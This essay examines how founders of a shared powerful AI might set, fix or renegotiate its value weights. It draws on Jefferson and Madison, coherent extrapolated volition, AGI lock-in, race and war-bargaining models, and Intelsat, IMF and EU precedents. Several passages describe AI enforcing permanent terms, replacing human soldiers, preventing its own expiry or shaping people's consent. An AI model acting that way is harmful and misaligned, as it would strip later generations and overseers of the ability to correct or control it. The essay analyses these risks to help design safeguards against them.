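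A stable rule can also protect minorities. A would have needed that protection when B, C and D could outvote it and cancel its payment. Madison expected a struggle each time the rules expired, between people who wanted to restore the old property rights and people who wanted to rewrite them. Dora might also want protection if she belonged to a small religious group. However, founders tend to protect the minorities they know about, above all themselves. A permanent extra share for A would protect it against its rivals, but also against Dora's generation, however poor they were. The argument for a stable rule is stronger when the rule protects whoever is outnumbered at the time.

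### Repeal, renewal and silence

Jefferson expected the objection that later people can always repeal a law they dislike. He replied that a power of repeal is worth less than an expiry date, because those who want repeal have to overcome unequal representation, factions and bribery. Madison pointed out that the same obstacles would stop people from renewing good laws, with worse results.

Suppose any decision about the AI's weights requires a two-thirds majority. Of the members, 40% want to keep the old weights, 35% want one replacement and 25% want another. If the old weights remain until the members vote to repeal them, they stay in force even though 60% of the members want to replace them. If the old weights instead expire unless the members vote to renew them, they expire and nothing replaces them.

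A powerful AI with no agreed objective could be more dangerous than one with an outdated objective. The founders would therefore have to specify what it does when the members can't agree. It might keep essential services running and start nothing new. But whichever group likes this default best can get it by rejecting every alternative, so the founders' choice of default still influences the outcome after their weights have expired.

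Madison also had a deeper objection. Jefferson would let a majority bind everyone for 19 years, and Madison asked what gives a majority that right. He thought it came from an agreement that everyone had to accept before a majority could overrule anyone. New adults would have to accept it too, or the society would need a unanimous vote on every law whenever somebody joined. He saw no way to avoid this except tacit consent, which treats people as having agreed if they don't object.

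Madison's argument from tacit consent works well against Jefferson, whose own scheme needs something like it for the person who comes of age a year after the founding. It gives much weaker grounds for holding Dora to the founders' terms. Silence is evidence of agreement when speaking up or leaving would make a difference. If the AI will enforce the terms whatever Dora says, she may keep quiet because she knows that objecting won't change them. Madison also infers consent only where nobody objects, so if Dora does object, he has to fall back on majority rule, which she never accepted either.

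Even open approval may mean little if the AI helped to produce it. Forethought's essay argues that a dictator with advanced AI might not need to watch the population, because the regime could design people, or at least AI citizens, who sincerely support it. In a milder case, an AI tutor teaches Dora to admire the founders' weights. Her approval would then reflect what the founders chose to teach, so her consent could count for much only if the AI stayed out of that part of her education.

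Although Madison disagreed with parts of Jefferson's principle, he wanted the United States to announce it and keep it in view, as a restraint on any generation that might impose unjust burdens on the next.

### A first design that its designers don't control

A and B could try to avoid binding anyone by leaving their own values out of the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes an AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and that acts only where those wishes agree strongly enough. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so the AI would count him as wanting box B.

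The AI would consider how strong and consistent people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A firm, consistent preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. The AI would also need more agreement to steer the world towards a particular future than to prevent one.

Yudkowsky thought that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and he wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the first design. He tested his proposal by imagining that al-Qaeda programmers were about to build the first powerful AI and were careful enough to worry about their own mistakes. He asked what advice he could give them. They would ignore advice to build it for his side, just as he would ignore advice to build it for theirs. The advice both sides would be most likely to accept is to look beyond their current beliefs and include everybody,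 so he concluded that he should follow it himself. If two rival projects both did so, each would have less to fear from the other finishing first, although Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether careful projects would still find something to fight over.

Yudkowsky's proposal is a starting procedure that can replace itself, so he left out even a bill of rights. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Someone 90% sure of each right, with independent chances of error, would have only a 35% chance of getting all ten correct. Yudkowsky also asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and noted that much of American life in 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800, including many abolitionists.

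Leaving out fixed rights puts minorities at risk. Yudkowsky admitted that nothing in his design ruled out 80% of humanity voting to exclude the other 20%. He suggested a "Last Judge" who would see the predicted result and could only approve or stop it. If the programmers rejected a result, they could try another version of the procedure, but he would allow them only about three attempts, because with more they would in effect be choosing the outcome.

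The proposal does much more for C's citizens than for Dora. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* summarizes it as having the AI do what currently existing humans would want under these improved conditions. C's citizens count because they exist at the founding, but Dora does not exist yet, so her interests matter only if the people alive then would care about them on reflection. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look ahead for decisions that people would later regret, and to hand control to ordinary voting once people were ready. Until then, Dora depends on other people's goodwill, as she would if the founders appointed proxies for the unborn.

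People's values might also fail to converge. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this as one of the proposal's two main problems, along with the difficulty of building it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop in that case instead of forcing an answer, so A and B would have to bargain over weights again.

### How long an AI could enforce the terms

Jefferson called enforcing an expired law an act of force, and he had in mind force supplied by living people. After fifty years, most of the soldiers and judges who uphold a constitution are newcomers, and if enough of them stop believing in it, it ends. AI could remove this check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would need far fewer human supporters.

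Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, give the most detailed account of how this could work. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue in three steps that AGI would let an institution pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years.

The institution first has to preserve what its founders meant. A written constitution leaves gaps, but the founders could discuss thousands of difficult cases with an AI and store the whole system for later generations to consult. The institution can also keep several digital copies and correct errors by using the version that most copies share. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%.

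The institution then has to keep its AI systems loyal. A system that keeps learning may drift from its original goals, so the institution could start a fresh copy of the original for any important decision and use other copies to supervise long-running systems. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. An institution worried enough about drift could even ban the philosophical arguments that might cause it.

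Finally, the institution has to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. If it already dominated the world economically and militarily, it could run more loyal AI systems than there were people and watch for weapons of mass destruction or rival institutions. It might also have to stop people from settling parts of space it didn't control, where they could build a rival. Dora's descendants would then have no more chance of leaving than she did.

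Past governments have been much less stable, and Finnveden and colleagues explain why they don't find this reassuring.

| What has ended or changed past regimes | Example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | One institution dominates the world |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and people may stop ageing |
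| New technology | Farming favoured more hierarchical societies | A dominant institution can survive the change or prevent it |
| Coups and revolts | Soldiers turn against the government or refuse to defend it | AI systems replace the soldiers |

The argument depends on removing most of these causes together, because removing only one might make little difference. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

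Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident about storing values and defending the institution, but less so about keeping AI systems loyal. They argue that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. Holden Karnofsky had earlier called lock-in a weak point in his own case for the importance of this century, partly because no detailed technical report supported it (Cold Takes, *Weak point in “most important century”*). *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of that detail, but it relies on argument rather than experiment, since nobody has run such an institution for even ten years.

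Forethought's essay builds on the same work and adds that two countries could bind each other through a treaty enforced by AI, provided each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey the treaty. This is close to what A and B have in mind, and it wouldn't require a world government. Forethought also thinks the word "lock-in" is misleading because it suggests that nobody could change the arrangement, while some of the most worrying cases involve rulers who could change it but never will.

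Much of this debate concerns millions of years, but Dora only needs to know about the next eighty or so. An AI that kept the founders' terms in force for one century would outlast her, and doing that would require far less than the strongest claims in *AGI and Lock-in* do.

The founders want the AI to be this reliable for their own sake. Finnveden and colleagues note that rivals who don't trust each other's promises could build an AI to enforce a compromise. But if B can't corrupt the AI, Dora's generation may be unable to correct it unless the founders build in a way to do so.

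### Fixing some terms and leaving others open

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Under this arrangement, B couldn't tamper with the AI in secret, but the members could still change it openly. The founders would then have to decide what a vote may change and who may vote.

The power to amend would not necessarily go to the public. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) expects that if a company, a state or a group of states builds a superintelligence, the obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to have final authority, including over changes to the AI's constitution. Dora gains little from a flexible AI if only the founders' appointees can change it.

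One compromise is to fix a minimum weight for everyone and let the rest vary, but that minimum may be worthless. In the earlier choice between plans X and Y, C needed a weight above one thirteenth, or about 7.7%, to change the AI's decision. A guaranteed weight of 5% would therefore leave C with plan X, which is worth nothing to it, just as a weight of zero would.

A minimum benefit would protect C better. Suppose the AI has to give every member an expected utility of at least 3. It could do this by tossing a coin between the two plans, which is worth 7 to A, 4.5 to B and 3 to C. For Dora, the minimum might be schooling, medical care and freedom of belief. The members could then adjust their shares of everything above the minimum as the population changed. The founders would still have to guess what later people will need, but guessing a short list of necessities is safer than guessing a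 complete set of weights.

Another compromise is to allow amendments but require a large majority, though the members may disagree about how large it should be. The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule could defeat it in a vote held under the rule itself.

Suppose there are nine members. Five want to require seven votes for a change, and four want to require only five. If the current rule requires five votes, the first group can raise the requirement to seven, so the five-vote rule isn't self-stable. The seven-vote rule is self-stable because the first group wants no other rule, so any alternative would get at most four of the seven votes it needs.

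Now ten newcomers join, all of whom want a simple majority, and the AI keeps the requirement at seven ninths of the membership. Of the 19 members, 14 want to lower it, but they need 15 votes. A rule can therefore be self-stable even though nearly three quarters of the members want to change it. Self-stability means that a rule will last among a given group, but it gives newcomers no reason to accept the rule. The founders could soften this problem by setting a high requirement at first, which protects their early investments, and lowering it on a fixed schedule as more people like Dora come of age.

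An expiry date puts the burden on people who want to keep the old terms. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. The period could also depend on how much computation has taken place, since AI might fit a century's worth of change into a few years.

Forethought's main example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Forethought says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This counts against the claim that nobody will share without permanent guarantees, because a partner who fears a bad bargain may prefer a short one.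 But it is a single case, and a satellite network doesn't give its managers the power to prevent renegotiation. A shared AI might, so the founders would have to make sure it couldn't block its own expiry or take irreversible steps before newcomers had a say.

Even an open procedure can trap later people. Yudkowsky originally wanted large changes to require broad agreement, but decided almost at once that this was too restrictive for a starting design. If people must compromise over every rule, they must also compromise over removing that requirement, and they may never manage to. He preferred to let a strong enough majority rewrite the whole procedure. That makes it easier for Dora's generation to correct the founders' mistakes, but also to impose permanent terms on their own children.

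Jefferson's plan had the same gap. He wanted France to write a 19-year limit on debts into its constitution, but by his own reasoning that clause would also lapse after 19 years. The next generation could then drop it and borrow at their grandchildren's expense. In Jefferson's time the grandchildren could have refused to pay, but if an AI enforces contracts indefinitely, a generation that removed the limit could bind every generation after it.

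A rule against permanent weights may therefore be one of the few things the founders should make permanent. Finnveden and colleagues make the related point that some stability may be necessary to prevent people from locking in bad values later. The rule would stop Dora from fixing the weights for her successors, but it would also have stopped A and B from fixing them for her.

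## Whether reopening the weights restarts the race for control

If no weights are permanent, each member knows that the group will renegotiate them one day. A state that expects to do badly in the next negotiation may decide to build its own AI while it is still ahead. A rule that protects Dora's generation could then start the race that A and B signed their agreement to avoid.

### What makes a race dangerous

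*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

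Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Say there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anybody is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, since it makes a difference only if the AI works. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

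$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when all of them know everyone's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
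|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

More enmity always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. A higher μ reduces the danger because skill then matters more than cutting corners. When μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

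The risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader takes risks when it knows a rival is close behind. Once teams know their own capability, publishing every team's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42% for two teams with an enmity of 0.5, but raises it from 33% to 42% with an enmity of 1 and μ at 2.

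If B leaves a shared AI, one project becomes two, and C may start a third if the founders keep it out. The quarrel that drives B away probably also raises enmity. These are good reasons to fear a breakup, but we can't use the model to judge how much to fear it, because its teams never bargain or share a system, and its percentages follow from assumptions that nobody has checked against real developers.

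### How a predictable loss can start a fight

War destroys some of what states are fighting over, so there is nearly always a division that both sides would prefer to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, explains why rational leaders might still fail to agree on one. They may hide their strength from each other to get better terms, or they may know the right division but not trust each other to keep to it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that several apparently different failures of trust all occur because power is about to shift a lot in a short time.

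Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. "Fighting" can mean a war, sabotage, or a race to build a rival AI. If A fights now, it has a 75% chance of winning everything in both years but loses 20 units in the fight, so fighting is worth 0.75 × 200 − 20 = 130. B is growing fast, and by next year it will be strong enough to insist on 80 units, leaving A with at most 20. Even if A gets all 100 units this year, peace is worth at most 120 to it, so A fights.

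B would gladly promise A 30 next year to prevent this. A doesn't believe the promise, because by then B will have no reason to give more than 20.

Powell's condition for a fight compares the size of the shift with what a fight would waste:

$$\text{rise in what the growing side can secure} \;>\; \text{total} - \text{what both could secure by fighting now}$$

If B would also lose 20 in a fight, it could secure 0.25 × 200 − 20 = 30 by fighting now. Next year it can secure 80, a rise of 50. Fighting now would leave the two states with 130 + 30 = 160 of the 200, wasting 40. Peace fails because B's rise of 50 is larger than the 40 wasted. If B could insist on only 70 next year, it could offer A 130, and A would have no reason to fight.

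A shared AI could solve this problem if it carried out next year's division regardless of what B wanted by then. Splitting each year's units 65 to 35 gives A 130 in total, as much as it expects from fighting, and one extra unit would make A strictly prefer peace. B gets 70 instead of 30. Next year B will want 80 instead of 35, so the AI has to be able to refuse.

Under this peace, C gets nothing if it joins next year, because A and B have already divided everything between them. They didn't need to, since A will keep the peace if it gets at least 130 over the two years and B will if it gets at least 30, which leaves 40. For example, the AI could give A 80 and B 20 this year, then give A 50, B 30 and C 20 next year. A still gets 130. B gets 50 instead of 70, but it has no reason to fight because that is more than the 30 it requires.

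The AI may not have to fix C's share in advance. If A takes all 100 this year, it needs a guarantee of only 30 next year, and the others can negotiate over the remaining 70 then. A fights because it fears that B and C will use a reopening to vote its share down to 20, and a guaranteed minimum removes that fear.

A's calculation also leaves out other people's losses, since the 20 is only what A would lose in a fight. If a race ends in disaster, C and Dora suffer too, but nothing makes A take that into account.

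A change in the weights can shift power, because if an AI allots computing capacity by weight, whoever gains weight in one round is stronger in the next. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which states bargain over militarily valuable territory and never fight as long as each small concession changes the balance only a little. Fighting can start when a small concession changes the balance suddenly, such as one that includes a mountain pass. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, patient states are sure to fight only if one side's chance of victory jumps by at least 25 percentage points. If a bare majority controls the AI, moving a member from 49% to 51% of the votes could have an effect that large, although a move from 30% to 32% would hardly matter.

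### Cheating while the talks go on

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can rely on a truce without a sheriff.

States face this problem when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose states A and B are competing for 100 units. A has a 70% chance of winning them all if it strikes first and a 40% chance if B does, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. A expects 70 − 10 = 60 from striking first, so it will hold back only if it gets at least 60. B expects 60 − 10 = 50 from striking first, so it will hold back only if A gets no more than 50. No division satisfies both. If each side lost 20 units by fighting, any share for A between 50 and 60 would satisfy both.

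*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states close to building superintelligence, and claims that hidden capabilities and, especially, untrustworthy promises create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Negotiating the weights of a shared AI could create a smaller version of the same danger. If a secret training run could give one member a decisive lead, each member has a reason to start one before the others do, and a long negotiation gives them time to do it.

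Secrecy adds to the problem. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct the Russians without explaining how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder. Similarly, an AI laboratory can't easily prove how good its secret system is without helping others copy it.

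### What the remedies prevent and what they assume

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A formula for the weights, fixed in advance | Haggling whenever somebody joins or grows | Members can't manipulate what the formula measures |
| Scheduled reviews, with the old weights as the default | Sudden demands, and periods with no valid weights | Members who like the old weights won't block every change |
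| Gradual change | A jump large enough to be worth fighting over | Power also changes slowly, or the AI can make the strong wait |
| Guaranteed minimums | A declining member's fear of losing nearly everything | The AI will enforce the minimum against the strongest members |
| Shares that newcomers can buy | Arguments about what a newcomer deserves | Newcomers can pay, and founders will sell votes as well as profits |
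| Compensation for leaving | A desperate break by a member that is losing | Somebody independent holds the money |
| Verification | A secret rival system during the talks | Inspectors can find one in time |

A formula for updating the weights can cause the fight it is meant to prevent. If the AI weighted its members by computing power, it would give B its 80 units next year, so A would fight this year. The weights therefore have to change more slowly than power does. But if they change too slowly, B gets much less than it could take by leaving, and the rule of least adjustment would then raise B's share.

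Gradual change has the same weakness. Moving B from 35 to 80 over ten years is easier on A, but B has to wait for something it could take now. Slowing the growth of power, perhaps by limiting new data centres, would deal with the cause. B would have to agree to that limit while it was still weak, and it might, because otherwise A would fight and leave B with 30.

Newcomers want both ownership and control. Selling them shares at a fair price preserves the value of what the founders own but reduces the founders' control. Suppose A and B each own 50 shares worth one unit apiece, and C pays 25 units for 25 new shares. The project now has C's 25 units as well, so each founder's holding is still worth 50 units, but each founder's vote drops from 50% to 40%. A founder that cares mostly about control may therefore refuse to sell at any price. Dora has nothing to pay with, so she gets shares only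 if somebody gives them to her.

Compensation for leaving would also have worked in the example, if A could be sure of leaving with 30 next year. Someone other than B would have to hold the 30, because otherwise A would again be relying on B's promise. Too generous a payment would tempt other members to leave.

The other remedies are worth little if members can build a rival system while they negotiate. Verification also removes a separate motive for fighting that Powell describes. A state that pays for deterrence every year may decide that one expensive attempt to remove the threat is cheaper in the long run. If inspectors can show that B has no rival project, A can stop paying for a standby project of its own. In the race model, open knowledge of everybody's capability can increase the danger, so inspectors could report whether anyone is training a forbidden system without reporting how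 advanced each laboratory is.

### Intelsat: a large founder that agreed to shrink

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the satellite organisation tied its members' votes to their use of the system. The 1964 agreement estimated use mainly from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. When new members joined, every founder's share fell in the same proportion, but newcomers together could never hold more than 17%. Forethought says this kept the American share above 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because reducing 60.1% by 17% leaves 49.9%, just short of a majority.

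Fourteen kinds of important decision needed more than a majority. They required the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the European members alone could delay such decisions but not block them permanently.

The same agreement required the United States to call the talks of 1969 to 1971. The permanent terms that followed in 1973 capped the American share at 40%, no matter how much the country used the system, and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

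The United States had expected to lose influence over time. According to Forethought, it wanted control in the early years, when members would choose the type of satellite, and was willing to have less afterwards. This resembles the version of the example in which A takes all 100 of the first year's units. In the 1960s the Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. So nobody had both a reason to break the agreement and the means to do it.

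The permanent agreement made room for competitors by including a procedure for approving separate regional systems, which the original had ruled out. A Soviet rival that began in 1971 stayed small, but national systems took business from Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. For telephone users, competition mostly meant lower prices, but if members of a shared AI gradually won permission to build their own, each new system would add a team to the race for control.

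### The IMF: reviews that one member can block

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Each member has a quota, which sets how much it pays in and most of its votes. The Fund's Articles of Agreement require a general review of quotas at least every five years. A change needs 85% of the votes, and the old quotas remain if a proposal fails. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so it can block any change alone.

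In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that moved more than six percentage points of quota shares to emerging and developing economies and raised China's share from about 4% to 6.4%. The US Congress didn't approve it until December 2015, and it took effect in January 2016. The next review ended in 2020 with no increase in quotas. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, which left the shares unchanged.

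The IMF also has a formula, based largely on the size of each country's economy, which has put China's share at about twice its actual quota. Members use the formula as a guide and then bargain. Two of the remedies, a formula and a calendar, have little force at the Fund because the member that would lose from a change can keep the old shares by doing nothing.

In July 2014, while the reform was waiting for approval from Congress, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed to set up a reserve pool of $100 billion. They complained about the delay in their declaration from the same summit, though they probably had other motives too. All five stayed in the IMF. A member can draw only 30% of its allowance from the pool without an IMF programme, so the pool still depends on the institution it partly competes with. A country with a stalled claim on a shared AI might hedge similarly by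 starting a small system of its own before deciding whether to leave.

### The EU Council: new weights with every enlargement

National ministers vote on European Union laws in the Council. Under the original 1958 rules, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had almost 6% of the votes but no influence on such proposals, because the other members' votes always added up to an even number, so its single vote could never bring the total from 11 to 12.

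The Council's members rewrote the list of voting weights at every enlargement. France's share of the votes fell from 23.5% in 1958 to 17.2% in 1973, when Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined, and to 8.2% by 2013, when Croatia did. The members couldn't put this off, because they couldn't admit a country without deciding how many votes it would get. A country that likes its old share in the IMF benefits from delay, but delay in the Council would have kept out newcomers the members had already decided they wanted.

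The hardest arguments were about the power to block laws. Before Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995, 23 votes were enough to stop a law, and Britain and Spain wanted to keep it that way even though the total number of votes was about to rise. The members raised the threshold to 26. In return, they promised that if opponents had between 23 and 25 votes, the Council would keep seeking wider agreement for a reasonable time before deciding.

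Changing the weights without admitting anyone took much longer. The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, gave Germany 29 votes and reserved 27 for Poland, although Germany had more than twice as many people. In December 2003 Spain and Poland refused to give up these terms, and a summit on a European constitution ended without agreement. The Treaty of Lisbon later replaced the list with a formula, under which most laws need the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. The loss of voting weight was easier to accept because the formula didn't apply until November 2014, and any state could still ask for a vote under the old weights until March 2017.

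With the formula in place, the Council didn't have to bargain over voting weights when Britain left in 2020. It took Britain's population out of the total.

No member of these organisations could expect that leaving would let it overpower all the others within a year or two. Courts and extensive trade also held European governments together. The organisations' history is useful for writing the terms of a review, particularly the default, but we can't infer from it whether a state about to build superintelligence would respect the result.

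### Buying into the company that builds the AI

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. The host government, probably the US, would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. In the preamble to a version from August 2025, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", though he adds that current arrangements only partly match it. He offers the model for comparison with other plans and doesn't claim to be very sure of it.

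Under this proposal, a latecomer buys shares at the current price. Nobody has to judge what it deserves, and the founders get paid for the risks they took, which partly addresses Madison's point about debts to earlier generations. How much control the latecomer gets depends on which class of shares it can buy. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares a thousand. Anyone could buy class A. Only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could hold the other classes, and important founding parties might receive class C. A latecomer would need a million class A shares to match the votes of a founder with a thousand class C shares. Bostrom also mentions a possible limit of about 20% for any one country.

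Owning part of a rival's project should weaken the motive to race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a two-team race, if the winner keeps two thirds of the benefits and the loser receives one third, enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, because the loser is half as well off as the winner. With μ at 1 and no information about capabilities, this lowers the risk of disaster from 50% to zero. But Bostrom thinks that, at present, shareholdings wouldn't persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, though they might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

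He defends the model's fairness by comparing it with an American national project, which would leave out the 95.8% of the world's population who live elsewhere. People with no savings would still own nothing, although he suggests that governments, religious organisations and charities could buy shares for them. People born later, such as Dora, are worse placed because, if AGI succeeds, the share price will already reflect its success by the time they are old enough to buy.

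The host government might also break its promise once the AI became valuable enough, which is the same problem as with next year's 20 units. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving a group of countries cryptographic keys. The data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. A large enough group could therefore stop a host that had seized the project, though no single country could shut it down.

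### A treaty with places for later members

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's design and includes a draft treaty. It is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong and doesn't plan to continue this line of research. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

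| Who holds the shares | Percentage |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members and companies, which buy in stages | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it doesn't attack the members and doesn't train very large AI models without the project's permission. In return it gets part of the profits, limited access to the AI and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Half of the 10% is split equally among these countries and half in proportion to population. Countries outside this group would lose all AI-related trade, so the plan uses both rewards and penalties to discourage outsiders from racing.

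Members vote in proportion to their shares, except companies, which have no vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two thirds. These include choosing the AI's values, turning away a willing applicant and amending the treaty. The founders together hold 67%, just over two thirds, so later members couldn't block anything the founders agreed on, even if they bought the entire 23% and also voted the reserved 10%. Forethought acknowledges that the membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to stop a single country from deciding everything.

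The smaller founders' position depends on whether non-voting and unsold shares count towards the total. If they do, the United States needs nearly 15 percentage points of support from others for a major decision. If only the founders' shares count, it holds 52 of 67, or 78%, and needs no other support. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires the consent of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty omits that condition. Adopting the treaty as written could therefore leave the other founders with much less protection than the summary offers.

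The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's biggest member could promise a review because it expected its lead to shrink. AGI might instead make the leading state much stronger. Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. A review a few years after AGI could come just after the largest shift in power the members ever experience, and states that expected to lose from that shift would have reason to worry about it long before the review.

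Part of Forethought's answer is to give each founder some direct control over the AI, so that a weakened founder would still have something to bargain with. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, all with off switches that every founder's leaders could use. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the AI, divide it among the founders and require two thirds of them to agree before anyone could unlock it. In the example with A and B, a switch would be enough to keep the peace if it raised what A could be sure of next year from 20 to 30. But only founders would have switches, so a later member would have to bargain without one until the founders decided to share them.
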